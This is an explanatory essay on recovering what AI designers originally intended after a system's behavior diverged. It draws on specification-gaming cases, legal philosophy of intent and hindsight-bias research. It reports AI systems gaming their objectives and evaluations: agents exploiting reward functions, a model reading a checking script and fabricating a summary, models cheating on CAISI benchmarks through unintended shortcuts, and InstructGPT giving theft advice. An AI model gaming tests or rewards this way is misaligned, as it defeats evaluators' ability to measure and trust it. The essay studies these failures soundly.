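# Reconstructing the original intent behind an AI specification after the system's behavior has diverged

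## What does it mean to recover the intent behind an AI specification?

An AI specification is whatever tells an AI system, or the process that trains it, what to do. Sometimes the system behaves in a way that its designers (the people who wrote or approved the specification) did not want, and they have to say what they had meant. Their answer determines whether the behavior counts as a fault and what needs to be fixed. OpenAI, for instance, has to choose in such cases between correcting a model and correcting its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. But designers give this answer after seeing the surprising behavior, and nobody seems to have directly measured how accurate their answers are. The nearest evidence comes from research on memory, legal disputes about what lawmakers meant, and software engineering.

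*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward was the game's score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent never finished the race, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

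The designers wrote that they had "assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal" of finishing. This is believable, but they wrote it after watching the boat circle, so it is a reconstruction of their original intent and can't replace a record of it. They probably hadn't written the reward function themselves. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the announcement of the software platform behind the boat experiment, the company read the on-screen scores of about 100 browser games and passed them to its agents as rewards. The makers of CoastRunners had devised that game's score for human players, so whatever OpenAI meant by it lay in the decision to use it.

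### Kinds of specification

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds into the robot, such as a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalizes slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Reconstructing intent means using the design specification, the revealed specification and any other surviving evidence to work back to the ideal specification, which may never have been written down.

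A reward function is only one form the design specification can take. Designers also write rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on looking up answers during a test, and rubrics to guide the people or models that grade a system's output. Users write small specifications too when they type prompts into a chatbot.

Prompts go wrong in much the same way as the boat's score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of office tasks in which one task file was empty, and told them that an automatic check would look only for an answer to every task in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking script and then invented a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model in the study exploited its specification at least sometimes in most of eight such settings. An action counted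 as an exploit if it scored highly and was "unintended by a model's developers or users". The researchers could apply that test easily because they had built the exploitable settings themselves, an advantage that designers lack when their own system surprises them.

### Four things "what we meant" can refer to

A designer who says "we meant it to finish the race" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

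A claim about intent may be about what the designers expected to happen. OpenAI described such an expectation when it stated its assumption that an agent with a high score would complete the course. An expectation can be wrong without any change in what the designer wants, and a designer can want something while doubting that it will happen.

The original intent may be what the designers wanted in the cases they had considered. OpenAI's account is less direct evidence of this than it looks, because it gives the goal of the game "as understood by most humans", which is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. The designers no doubt shared this understanding, but the cases they had in mind were presumably ordinary races, in which scoring well and finishing go together.

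The intent could also be the purpose that the specification served. OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for measuring how well reinforcement learning systems perform on racing games, and it is unclear whether the boat failed by that standard. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that when researchers use games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, because the algorithm has achieved the objective it was given. The same behavior is a failure if the aim is to get the task itself done. "Performance on racing games" could mean skill at maximizing a given reward, in which case the circling boat did well, or skill at racing, in which case it failed.

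Finally, the claim may be about what the designers would have said about a case they never considered. If someone had asked them in advance whether a boat circling a lagoon should outscore one that finishes, they would almost certainly have said no. Their answer is harder to guess if the boat collects every target on the course but comes in last, or makes one detour through the lagoon and still wins. They might have had an answer ready, or they might have had to invent one when asked.

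None of these is the same as what designers now wish they had written. OpenAI's account also suggests remedies, including human demonstrations and a small amount of human feedback. These are sensible, but they were proposed after the failure, so they are weak evidence of what anyone had in mind when the game was added to the benchmark.

### How the source of the divergence changes the evidence

Behavior can diverge from intent because the specification was wrong. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In a case like this, the reward function cannot show what the designers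 wanted, because it is the part they got wrong. They need other evidence, such as a task description or a picture of a finished stack made beforehand.

Designers cannot rely on their own surprise to tell whether a system has departed from their intent. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with a move that proved pivotal to winning the game, and its makers were delighted. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

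The specification can also be right while training produces a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, navigating skillfully but losing reward throughout, even though the penalties were visible to it. Here the specification is good evidence of intent, because it rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. The designers have to establish that the feedback during training was correct, and the training record is the useful evidence for that.

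Such a record can be hard to find. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. One explanation is that the raters had seen few harmful questions, so the model learned to be informative whatever the topic. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If they therefore preferred the harmful answers, the model did what its training rewarded, and the case is not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers later guessed that the ratings on such questions had been noisy, with only some raters preferring the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues left the question open, though a sample of the actual ratings would have been better evidence than the developer's guess.

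A third possibility is that nobody had thought of the case. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, describes an agent learning to play Pokémon Red. Its programmer wanted it to explore, so he rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent got outdoors and then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly new screens. If the programmer had not thought about animation, no note or message could show what he wanted the agent to do about it. A note could show that he meant the reward to encourage exploration, and if his tests didn't cover animation, that would support the claim that he had overlooked it. He would then have to argue from that purpose to how the agent should treat animation.

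This third source overlaps with the other two, as the boat example shows. Writers usually classify the boat's behavior as specification gaming. Yet Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. It would be equally fair to say that the score was a tolerable reward for most courses and that nobody had thought about this one. Which description is right depends on what the designers had in mind when they adopted the score, so diagnosing the failure requires first reconstructing their intent.

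### Judgments that already rest on reconstruction

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests what AI models can do, and it has had to decide when a model's success on a test is genuine. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the center by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and its implementation, in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement. CAISI's *Background* to the definition emphasizes "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's". A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule or showing any sign that it understood what the evaluator expected.

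On one of CAISI's benchmarks, a model must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, but the automatic grader checks only whether the server ends up in a certain state, such as unresponsive. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped answering. Successes of this sort made up at least 4.8 percent of the logs on that benchmark. On a software-repair benchmark, CAISI had allowed internet access so that models could install the packages they needed, and OpenAI's o3 used it to look up how the library's own developers had fixed the bug. The permission literally covered this, so CAISI had to appeal to the reason for the permission to call it cheating.

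The center also had to reconstruct its own intentions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the earlier instructions for the server benchmark never told models that they had to use the specified vulnerability. The instructions did restrict models to the information and files provided. CAISI says it nonetheless considered it reasonable for a model to download the target software's source code, as a human researcher often would, and it has rewritten the rule to permit this. CAISI may have held this view all along, but it does not say when it formed the view, and the wording of the old rule suggests otherwise.

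*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as using out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts to a solution that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". This definition avoids having to separate what was originally intended from what should be permitted now. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to discard invalid results, but recovering the original intent requires separating the two.

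### What would make a reconstruction reliable

Designers can misreport their intentions in good faith, particularly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable a known outcome was. A reconstruction therefore needs to be checked against something besides the designers' own accounts.

The better check is a contemporaneous record, meaning a document, message, test or example made before anyone knew about the divergence. CAISI's experience suggests how much such a record can help. To search its logs for cheating, the center used several AI models as independent reviewers and combined their scores. At first the reviewers flagged legitimate solutions as unintended, particularly in puzzles where the answer can be hidden in many ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the benchmark's solution files and write-ups.

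But a record has to address the disputed point, and it has to date from before the designers saw the system's behavior diverge. In the boat case, the closest thing to a record is the Universe announcement, published sixteen days before the account of the boat. OpenAI reported there that reinforcement learning had "worked" on several racing games, but didn't say whether working meant finishing or scoring. The designers may also have already seen the boat circling by then.

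Without a record, one can check whether people who reconstruct the intent independently reach the same answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than a record, because people can agree on a reading that comes easily to outsiders, regardless of what the designers thought. People who know racing games will say that the boat was supposed to finish the race, and they would say so even if OpenAI had only wanted an agent that maximized its score.

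Sources that agree about the intent are also less often independent than they appear. Krakovna and colleagues give the boat's intended goal as finishing as quickly as possible, and describe the points for targets as a "shaping reward", an extra reward that designers add to guide learning. Dharna and colleagues give the goal as finishing ahead of the other players, and call CoastRunners an Atari game, a description absent from OpenAI's 2016 account. Both retellings rely on that account and share an author, Victoria Krakovna. Their agreement that the boat should have finished the race therefore adds no evidence beyond OpenAI's own account, and the details have changed with each retelling.

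Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. CAISI looked for transcripts its reviewers disagreed on and used them to find rules that needed rewriting. When careful people work separately from the same materials and reach different answers, those materials are not enough to determine what the designers meant. This matters most for cases nobody considered, because no record of a decision about them can exist and, of the two checks, only agreement is available.

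## Did the designers have an intention about the surprising case?

Records and independent readers can help recover an intention only if the designers had one. The programmer of the Pokémon agent apparently hadn't thought about animated water, so any intention he now reports about it may not be one he had when he wrote the reward. Legal philosophers have debated the same problem since the 1950s, mostly using the example of an imaginary rule about a park.

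### Vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. He said the rule plainly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He described general words as having a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Researchers now also use the rule in experiments.

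Hart later made a claim about rule-makers that matters more for reconstructing intent than his point about words. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and that this leaves their aims partly unsettled. When they ban vehicles, they are thinking of clear examples such as cars, buses and motorcycles, and they have decided that peace and quiet is worth excluding them. But they have never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so "our aim is, in this direction, indeterminate". When they do decide that case, they choose between the two interests and make their original aim more definite.

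If Hart is right, a designer who explains what he meant about an unforeseen case may think he is remembering a decision when he is making one. A more detailed specification wouldn't prevent this. Hart thought that rule-makers who fix the meaning of their terms too rigidly settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A programmer who never considered rippling water might define a new screen as one in which a certain number of pixels have changed, and his formula would still give a definite result for the water. A precise specification is therefore poor evidence that anybody thought about the cases it covers.

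Hart thought some unforeseen cases were already settled, though. He observed that people can sensibly make a flat rule against killing because very few circumstances would change their view of it. The circling boat in CoastRunners is arguably a similar case. If OpenAI's designers wanted the agent to race, that aim ruled out circling in a lagoon even if they never imagined one, since nothing about the lagoon would give them a reason to prefer circling to finishing.

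Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words alone settle even the easy cases. He asked what Hart would say about his rule against vehicles in the park if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck there on a pedestal. Fuller argued that we exclude an ordinary car without hesitation because it would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, such as keeping the park quiet or protecting people on foot. He also imagined a law that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train sits upright, snoring gently. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but is arrested before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge would betray the law by fining the second man and freeing the passenger, and he clearly expected the answer no.

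In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) considers the station the better example, because a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the snoring passenger is certainly asleep. He adds that the truck is a problem only because "vehicle" already has a meaning that covers it. Nobody would think the rule forbade a memorial bed of poppies. A rule's wording and its purpose are therefore separate and can conflict, as they did when the boat collected a high score without racing.

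Fuller's reply is of limited help with intent. Schauer points out that Fuller took a law's purpose to be what a reasonable person might see a reasonable law as serving, which is "very different from the intentions or mental states" of its drafters. His method could produce an excellent answer about the toy car that no rule-maker ever held. It might also produce two conflicting answers if the rule could serve either quiet or safety. Both purposes count against a noisy car, but only safety counts against a silent toy car, which could still knock somebody over.

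### Open texture

Hart called this unsettledness "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and asked whether it would still be a cat. He distinguished such cases from vagueness. People can remove the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing on a height, say 1.835 meters, but they can't remove open texture this way because they don't know what kind of case will raise the next doubt.

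Open texture often becomes apparent when an assumption everyone shared stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother", which caused little trouble when the woman who produced the egg always carried the child. "Doing well at a racing game" may have been a similar phrase for OpenAI until an agent scored well without racing.

Many philosophers make an exception for scientific terms such as "gold". They hold that these terms refer to whatever has the right underlying nature, so science can settle whether a doubtful sample counts. Few of the important words in AI specifications work this way. Designers use "helpful", "harmful" and "explore" to sort things for human purposes, so science can't settle what those words cover.

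The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami makes a different criticism in the journal *Philosophical Investigations*, that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Designers need the same distinction. A designer who can't say what she meant by "harmful" in some odd case may have forgotten, and an old message could remind her. But she may never have meant anything definite, in which case searching won't help.

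### Abstract, concrete and counterfactual intentions

An author can also have more than one intention behind the same words. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished abstract intentions from concrete ones. The framers of the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments had the abstract intention of forbidding cruelty and concrete intentions about particular punishments they thought cruel. Dworkin held that both are genuine and that it makes no sense to ask which is the true one, as Whittington explains in *Dworkin's "Originalism"*.

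*Inferring and Explaining*, a philosophy textbook, has a more everyday example. Someone advises a colleague to judge tenure candidates by their teaching and research, and makes clear that he thinks Professor Green falls short. The colleague looks at Green's record and finds it excellent. Voting for Green would follow the abstract intention behind the advice but go against the concrete one.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI system. Suppose a designer forbids a medical chatbot to give harmful advice, believing that it is harmful to tell patients their odds of survival. The chatbot gives the odds, and most patients turn out to be better off for knowing. The designer can truthfully say both that she meant to forbid this and that she meant to forbid only harm. Even a perfect record of her thoughts would confirm both statements, so on Dworkin's view somebody would still have to decide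 which intention should govern.

Whittington disagrees. He thinks how broad a principle the authors chose is a question of historical fact, which broad wording alone cannot settle. His position is more attractive for AI specifications than for an eighteenth-century constitution, because designers sometimes put worked examples next to a rule. If one of the examples had marked survival odds as a violation, that would be good evidence that the designer meant the rule to include her own view of harm, and not just whatever turns out to be harmful.

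When authors had no concrete intention about a case, people often ask what the authors would have said about it. In 1889 a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the inheritance. The court denied it to him, partly because the judges were sure the legislators would have dealt with murderous heirs if they had thought of them.

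Canale and Tuzet, in *Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals*, object that the legislators' silence is equally compatible with the opposite guess. They compare the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If the two had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? The answer depends on whose nationality one holds fixed. They don't dismiss such reasoning altogether, since some claims about what would have happened are obviously true. And the court could hold fixed the old legal maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which the legislators presumably accepted.

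Manning, in *Inside Congress's Mind*, reports Dworkin's argument that an answer about what legislators would have intended depends on how generally one puts the question. For example, two different questions apply to a boat that makes one detour through the lagoon and still wins. OpenAI's designers might have said no if asked whether an agent should get credit for points that do nothing to help it finish, but yes if asked whether the agent that wins with the highest score has done best.

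The answer also depends on which circumstances the imagined conversation includes. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two law professors whom Manning quotes, wondered whether a court guessing at a legislature's response should consider the pressure groups of the time. Designers are more likely to be under pressure from a deadline. They might have disapproved of a behavior without writing anything to prevent it. OpenAI's designers, for example, might have condemned the circling and still kept the score as the reward, because writing a special reward for every game on their platform would have taken too long.

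A counterfactual answer is trustworthy if it stays the same under every reasonable phrasing of the question. The answer would probably stay the same for a boat that never finishes, at least among designers who cared about racing, but probably not for the boat that makes a detour and wins.

### When several people wrote the specification

These difficulties arise even for a designer working alone, but many specifications have several authors, and OpenAI's Model Spec has dozens of contributors. The American legal scholar Max Radin argued in 1930 that a legislature has no discoverable intention about a disputed case. In a passage that Manning quotes, Radin called the chance that several hundred legislators all had the same situations in mind "infinitesimally small". Most of them only voted yes, and a yes vote can have hundreds of motives.

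Manning finds the same skepticism among legal thinkers who agree on little else. Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice, was a leading advocate of textualism, the view that a law means what its words meant to a reasonable reader when it was enacted. He claimed that the legislature had no intent about 99.99 percent of the questions of interpretation that reach the courts.

Radin's argument is weaker for a small team. He conceded that one might conceivably learn everything in the mind of a drafter, or of half a dozen committee members who approved every word. But knowing what each member thought doesn't always reveal what the group thought. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this point in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), using the mathematics of voting. Suppose three designers are choosing between reward functions A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and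 the other C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever function they adopt, a majority would have preferred a different one, and the result may depend on the order in which they voted.

A group can also be inconsistent in its reasons even when every member is consistent, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three designers are deciding how a chatbot should handle a question about picking locks. They all agree that it should refuse if the information is dangerous and its answer would add to what anyone can easily find, and answer otherwise. They judge the case as follows.

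| Designer | Is the information dangerous? | Would the answer add anything? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the designers accepts each premise, and all of them agree that the chatbot should refuse if both are true, yet a majority wants it to answer. Suppose the chatbot refuses and the company asks whether the team intended this. An investigator who interviews the designers about their reasons will conclude that it did, but one who asks them about the lock question itself will conclude that it didn't. The investigators will disagree even if every designer remembers accurately, because the team had no single view of the case unless it had agreed beforehand whether the votes on the premises or the vote on the lock question would count.

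That exception matters because groups do agree on procedures. James Landis, a Harvard law professor, answered Radin in 1930 by arguing that a legislature's records, read by someone who knows how it works, often show what it meant by its words. If members rely on a committee's explanation when they vote for a bill, they can adopt that explanation without all picturing the same cases.

Richard Ekins, an Oxford legal scholar, developed a fuller reply in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). By Manning's account, Ekins agrees that one cannot add up the intentions of individual members, but argues that a group can adopt a procedure for choosing a plan and that the group intends the plan it chooses. On this view, if the three designers had agreed to vote on the two premises and apply the rule to the results, the team would have intended the refusal, even though two of its members wanted an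 answer.

Manning objects that Ekins describes an ideal legislature. Ekins himself doubts that Congress fits the description, because so many people there can block a bill. Manning wrote after a survey of congressional drafters had raised new questions about this skepticism, but he still maintains that what counts as Congress's decision is partly a normative choice. A small AI team with one approved design document is probably closer to Ekins's ideal than Congress is, though lawyers and product managers at a large company can also force late changes. In either setting, the shared plan covers only what the group agreed on, so if the designers had agreed on nothing that bears on locks, having a procedure wouldn't give them an intention about locks.

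### Preferences that people construct when asked

Even a single designer considering a case directly may have no settled view of it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already hold. In the best-known experiments, people compared a bet that offered a good chance of a small prize with one that offered a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price probably draws attention to the size of the prize because both are amounts of money. Neither answer is better evidence of what the person wanted all along.

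A designer's verdict on the boat that makes a detour and wins might shift in the same way, depending on whether she ranks it against other boats or scores its driving out of ten. If so, an answer collected before the divergence would not purely reflect her intent either, because it would partly depend on how the question was asked.

In a 1998 review of consumer research, however, James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne accepted that people can have firm, stable preferences about things they know well. A designer who has watched hundreds of ordinary races and thrown out agents that failed to finish doesn't have to construct a preference for finishing.

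### What is left to recover

The arguments are weakest against claims about what designers wanted in the cases they had considered. Hart thought the rule-makers' aim was settled for the car and the bus, and preferences are also most likely to be stable in these cases. A team can have such preferences too, as long as its members agreed or had a way to settle their disagreements.

What each designer expected is also a fact, though members of a team may have expected different things. OpenAI's assumption that a high-scoring agent would finish the course could have been definite even if nobody had imagined the behavior that refuted it.

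Designers who had no intention about the surprising case can still have had a more general purpose that applies to it. The Pokémon programmer wanted the agent to explore, and standing and watching the water is not exploring in any ordinary sense. Purpose is less useful when a specification served several aims that conflict in the surprising case, or when a reasonable reader has supplied an aim that the designers never had.

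We can recover what designers would have said about a case they never considered only if the answer doesn't depend on how the question is framed or which reasonable circumstances we hold fixed. Suppose the Pokémon agent had stayed in town to talk to every passer-by. It would have seen new screens and some new information without leaving town. The programmer could say whether that counts as exploring, but he would probably be adding to what he had originally meant.

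## How well do people remember what they expected and intended?

Even a designer who had a definite expectation or intention has to remember it, and by the time anyone asks, she knows how the system behaved. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's memory of what they thought beforehand. Most of their experiments concern expectations, because a researcher can easily ask people for a probability before an event and ask them to recall it afterwards. There is much less research on how people remember their intentions and reasons.

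### Predictions about Nixon's travels

Before President Nixon visited China in February 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Between two weeks and several months later, they gave the students an unannounced second questionnaire, asking them to reproduce their original probabilities and then mark which outcomes they believed had occurred. About 120 students completed both questionnaires.

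Roughly two thirds of the students shifted their answers mostly toward what they believed had happened. The effect came mainly from events that had occurred. After two weeks, 67 percent of the students tended to remember giving such events a higher probability than they had, and after three to six months 84 percent did. For events that hadn't occurred, only 57 percent tended to remember giving a lower probability than they had, which could be chance.

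Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. For events that students thought had happened, the recalled probability was about 54 percentage points plus 0.37 times the original estimate, so a student who had given such an event 10 percent would remember giving it roughly 58. Some of this increase could be forgetting, which tends to pull low estimates up and high ones down. But when students thought an event had not happened, they remembered an original 10 percent as about 13, so most of the increase to 58 probably came from knowing the outcome. The exact numbers are uncertain because some of the points used to fit the lines rest on five or fewer judgments.

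The students also forgot how often events had surprised them. Of the outcomes they had called impossible, 10 percent happened, as far as they knew. Yet in the second questionnaire they recalled very few outcomes happening that they had given less than a 30 percent chance.

On the second questionnaire, students who couldn't remember a probability had to give the one they would have given at the time. Their answers so mix memory with reconstruction, as a designer's account usually does. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, had to say what they would have answered beforehand. Judged against the typical predictions of the other students, over 60 percent of them erred in the same direction. Few designers put a number on their expectations, so most are in the position of these 64 students. But Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that stating a prediction had protected the other students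 from the error.

A designer who remembers foreseeing a problem more clearly than she did can also misreport what she wanted. Suppose one of OpenAI's designers had thought there was a small chance that the boat in CoastRunners would score well without finishing, and later remembers having been seriously worried about it. Someone who foresees a loophole and leaves it open seems to have accepted it, so her distorted memory would make an oversight look like a deliberate choice.

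### Judging as if one didn't know

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) had students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned nothing about how it ended, while others read a final sentence that gave one of four endings as the true one. Students without an ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, the reported ending seemed more likely to the students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

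He then asked new students, who also read an ending, to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. The increase was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when others tried to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending. A manager or outside investigator who wants to establish what a design team could have known has a similar task. Investigators who had no part in the design apparently still have this bias, even though they don't share the team's self-interest.

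The endings also changed how students read the evidence. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for those who read no ending. Designers who reread their old messages after a failure face the same problem. If one message in a thousand had remarked that the score might not track progress on some courses, it would probably stand out afterwards, whether or not anybody had taken it seriously. A record made at the time preserves the words people used, but later readers still have to judge how much those words mattered then.

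In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) call the Nixon study's approach a memory design and the Gurkha study's a hypothetical design. They also divide the bias into three components. Memory distortion is when people misremember their earlier judgment, inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is people's belief that they themselves could have predicted it. A design team would need a different check for each component.

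| Component | What a designer might say | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "We gave this a serious chance of happening." | The estimate she gave at the time |
| Inevitability | "That reward was bound to produce this." | Further training runs with the same reward |
| Foreseeability | "I could have seen it coming." | Predictions by similar people who haven't seen the result |

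One component of hindsight bias can occur without the others. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had 91 people imagine everyday situations that turned out well or badly. Participants' memories of what they had expected shifted toward the outcome, yet they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. A designer may therefore sincerely say that nobody could have foreseen the failure and still misremember how likely she had thought it was.

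### The size of the bias

One common measure expresses the shift in memory as a share of the greatest shift possible. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, give the formula, which dates from a 1988 study by Wolfgang Hell and colleagues:

shift = (recalled estimate − original estimate) / (true value − original estimate)

Say a designer gave a failure a 10 percent chance, and after it happened she recalls having given it 40 percent. The true value is 100 because the failure occurred, so her shift is (40 − 10) / (100 − 10), or one third. A colleague who gave it 70 percent and recalls 80 has also moved a third of the way, since (80 − 70) / (100 − 70) is one third. A negative result means the person's memory has moved away from the outcome.

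The formula exaggerates small memory errors when the original estimate was nearly right. Someone who said 95 percent and recalls 90 has a shift of minus 100 percent, although her memory is off by only five points. Kaida and Kaida dropped values beyond 100 percent in either direction for this sort of reason. A single shift is also hard to interpret, because people misremember numbers even when they learn nothing new. Researchers therefore use many questions, or compare people who learn the answer with people who don't. Nobody can calculate a shift for a designer whose original estimate has not survived.

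Kaida and Kaida found that the bias grew with the amount people had to keep in mind. Their 63 participants answered general questions, memorized the correct answers and tried to recall their own first answers three and a half hours later. On the same 20 questions, those who had memorized 50 answers showed more bias than those who had memorized 20. A designer who has settled hundreds of details in a specification has much more to keep in mind than these participants did.

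Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the typical size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and the judgments people give. Squaring r shows that about 3 percent of the variation in judgments is associated with knowing the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of .39 standard deviations (d = .39) between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't.

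The two results are closer than they look, because an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35 when the groups are of equal size. This is a fairly small effect by the usual standards of psychology, but Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that it could change the decisions of 0 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task and the information they get.

Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a tower, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A surprising AI failure is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average may overstate the bias among designers. The average of .39 also doesn't show how biased a particular designer is, because it is compatible with many people remembering accurately and some being badly wrong. This matters because a company usually has to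 rely on the memories of two or three people.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias again among 890 people. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, gives their effect as d = 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 Brazilians in a study whose plan they had preregistered. Across all their comparisons, the pooled effect was only d = 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but its title and summary are so similar to theirs that it may be an earlier report of the same project.

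It is unclear why the results differ so much. All these replications used the hypothetical design, so they test less directly whether people misremember estimates they really gave than whether people can imagine not knowing an outcome. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) addresses misremembering, following up an earlier finding that people's memory of an estimate shifts even when they learn only the true values of other things in the same domain. If that holds for AI, a designer who has read about other companies' failed reward functions might misremember what she expected of her own, even if nothing has gone wrong with it yet.

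### Surprise and explanation

A shocking result protects people from hindsight bias only some of the time, even though they might be expected to remember their shock. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an account by the psychologist Mark Pezzo, who separates the surprise people feel at first from the surprise that remains after they try to explain the outcome. In his account, an outcome that matches expectations causes no surprise and leaves little room for bias. If the outcome surprises people and they find an explanation, they come to feel that they could have worked it out, and the bias is strong. If they can't find one, they remain surprised, and the bias shrinks or even reverses, in which case they underestimate how well they could have predicted the outcome.

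An experiment with traffic animations by Dustin Calvillo and Dayna Gomes fits this pattern. They asked some people to stop an animation as soon as they were certain that two cars would crash. Others saw how it ended and then judged when a person who hadn't seen the ending would stop it. Their judgments showed no bias for unsurprising crashes. They thought others would recognize the danger sooner than people really did when the crash was moderately surprising, and later than people really did when it was very surprising.

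Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, suggest that people may take the feeling of surprise itself as a sign that their prediction was far from the outcome. Surprise may also lead them to remember more of the information that made the outcome seem unlikely.

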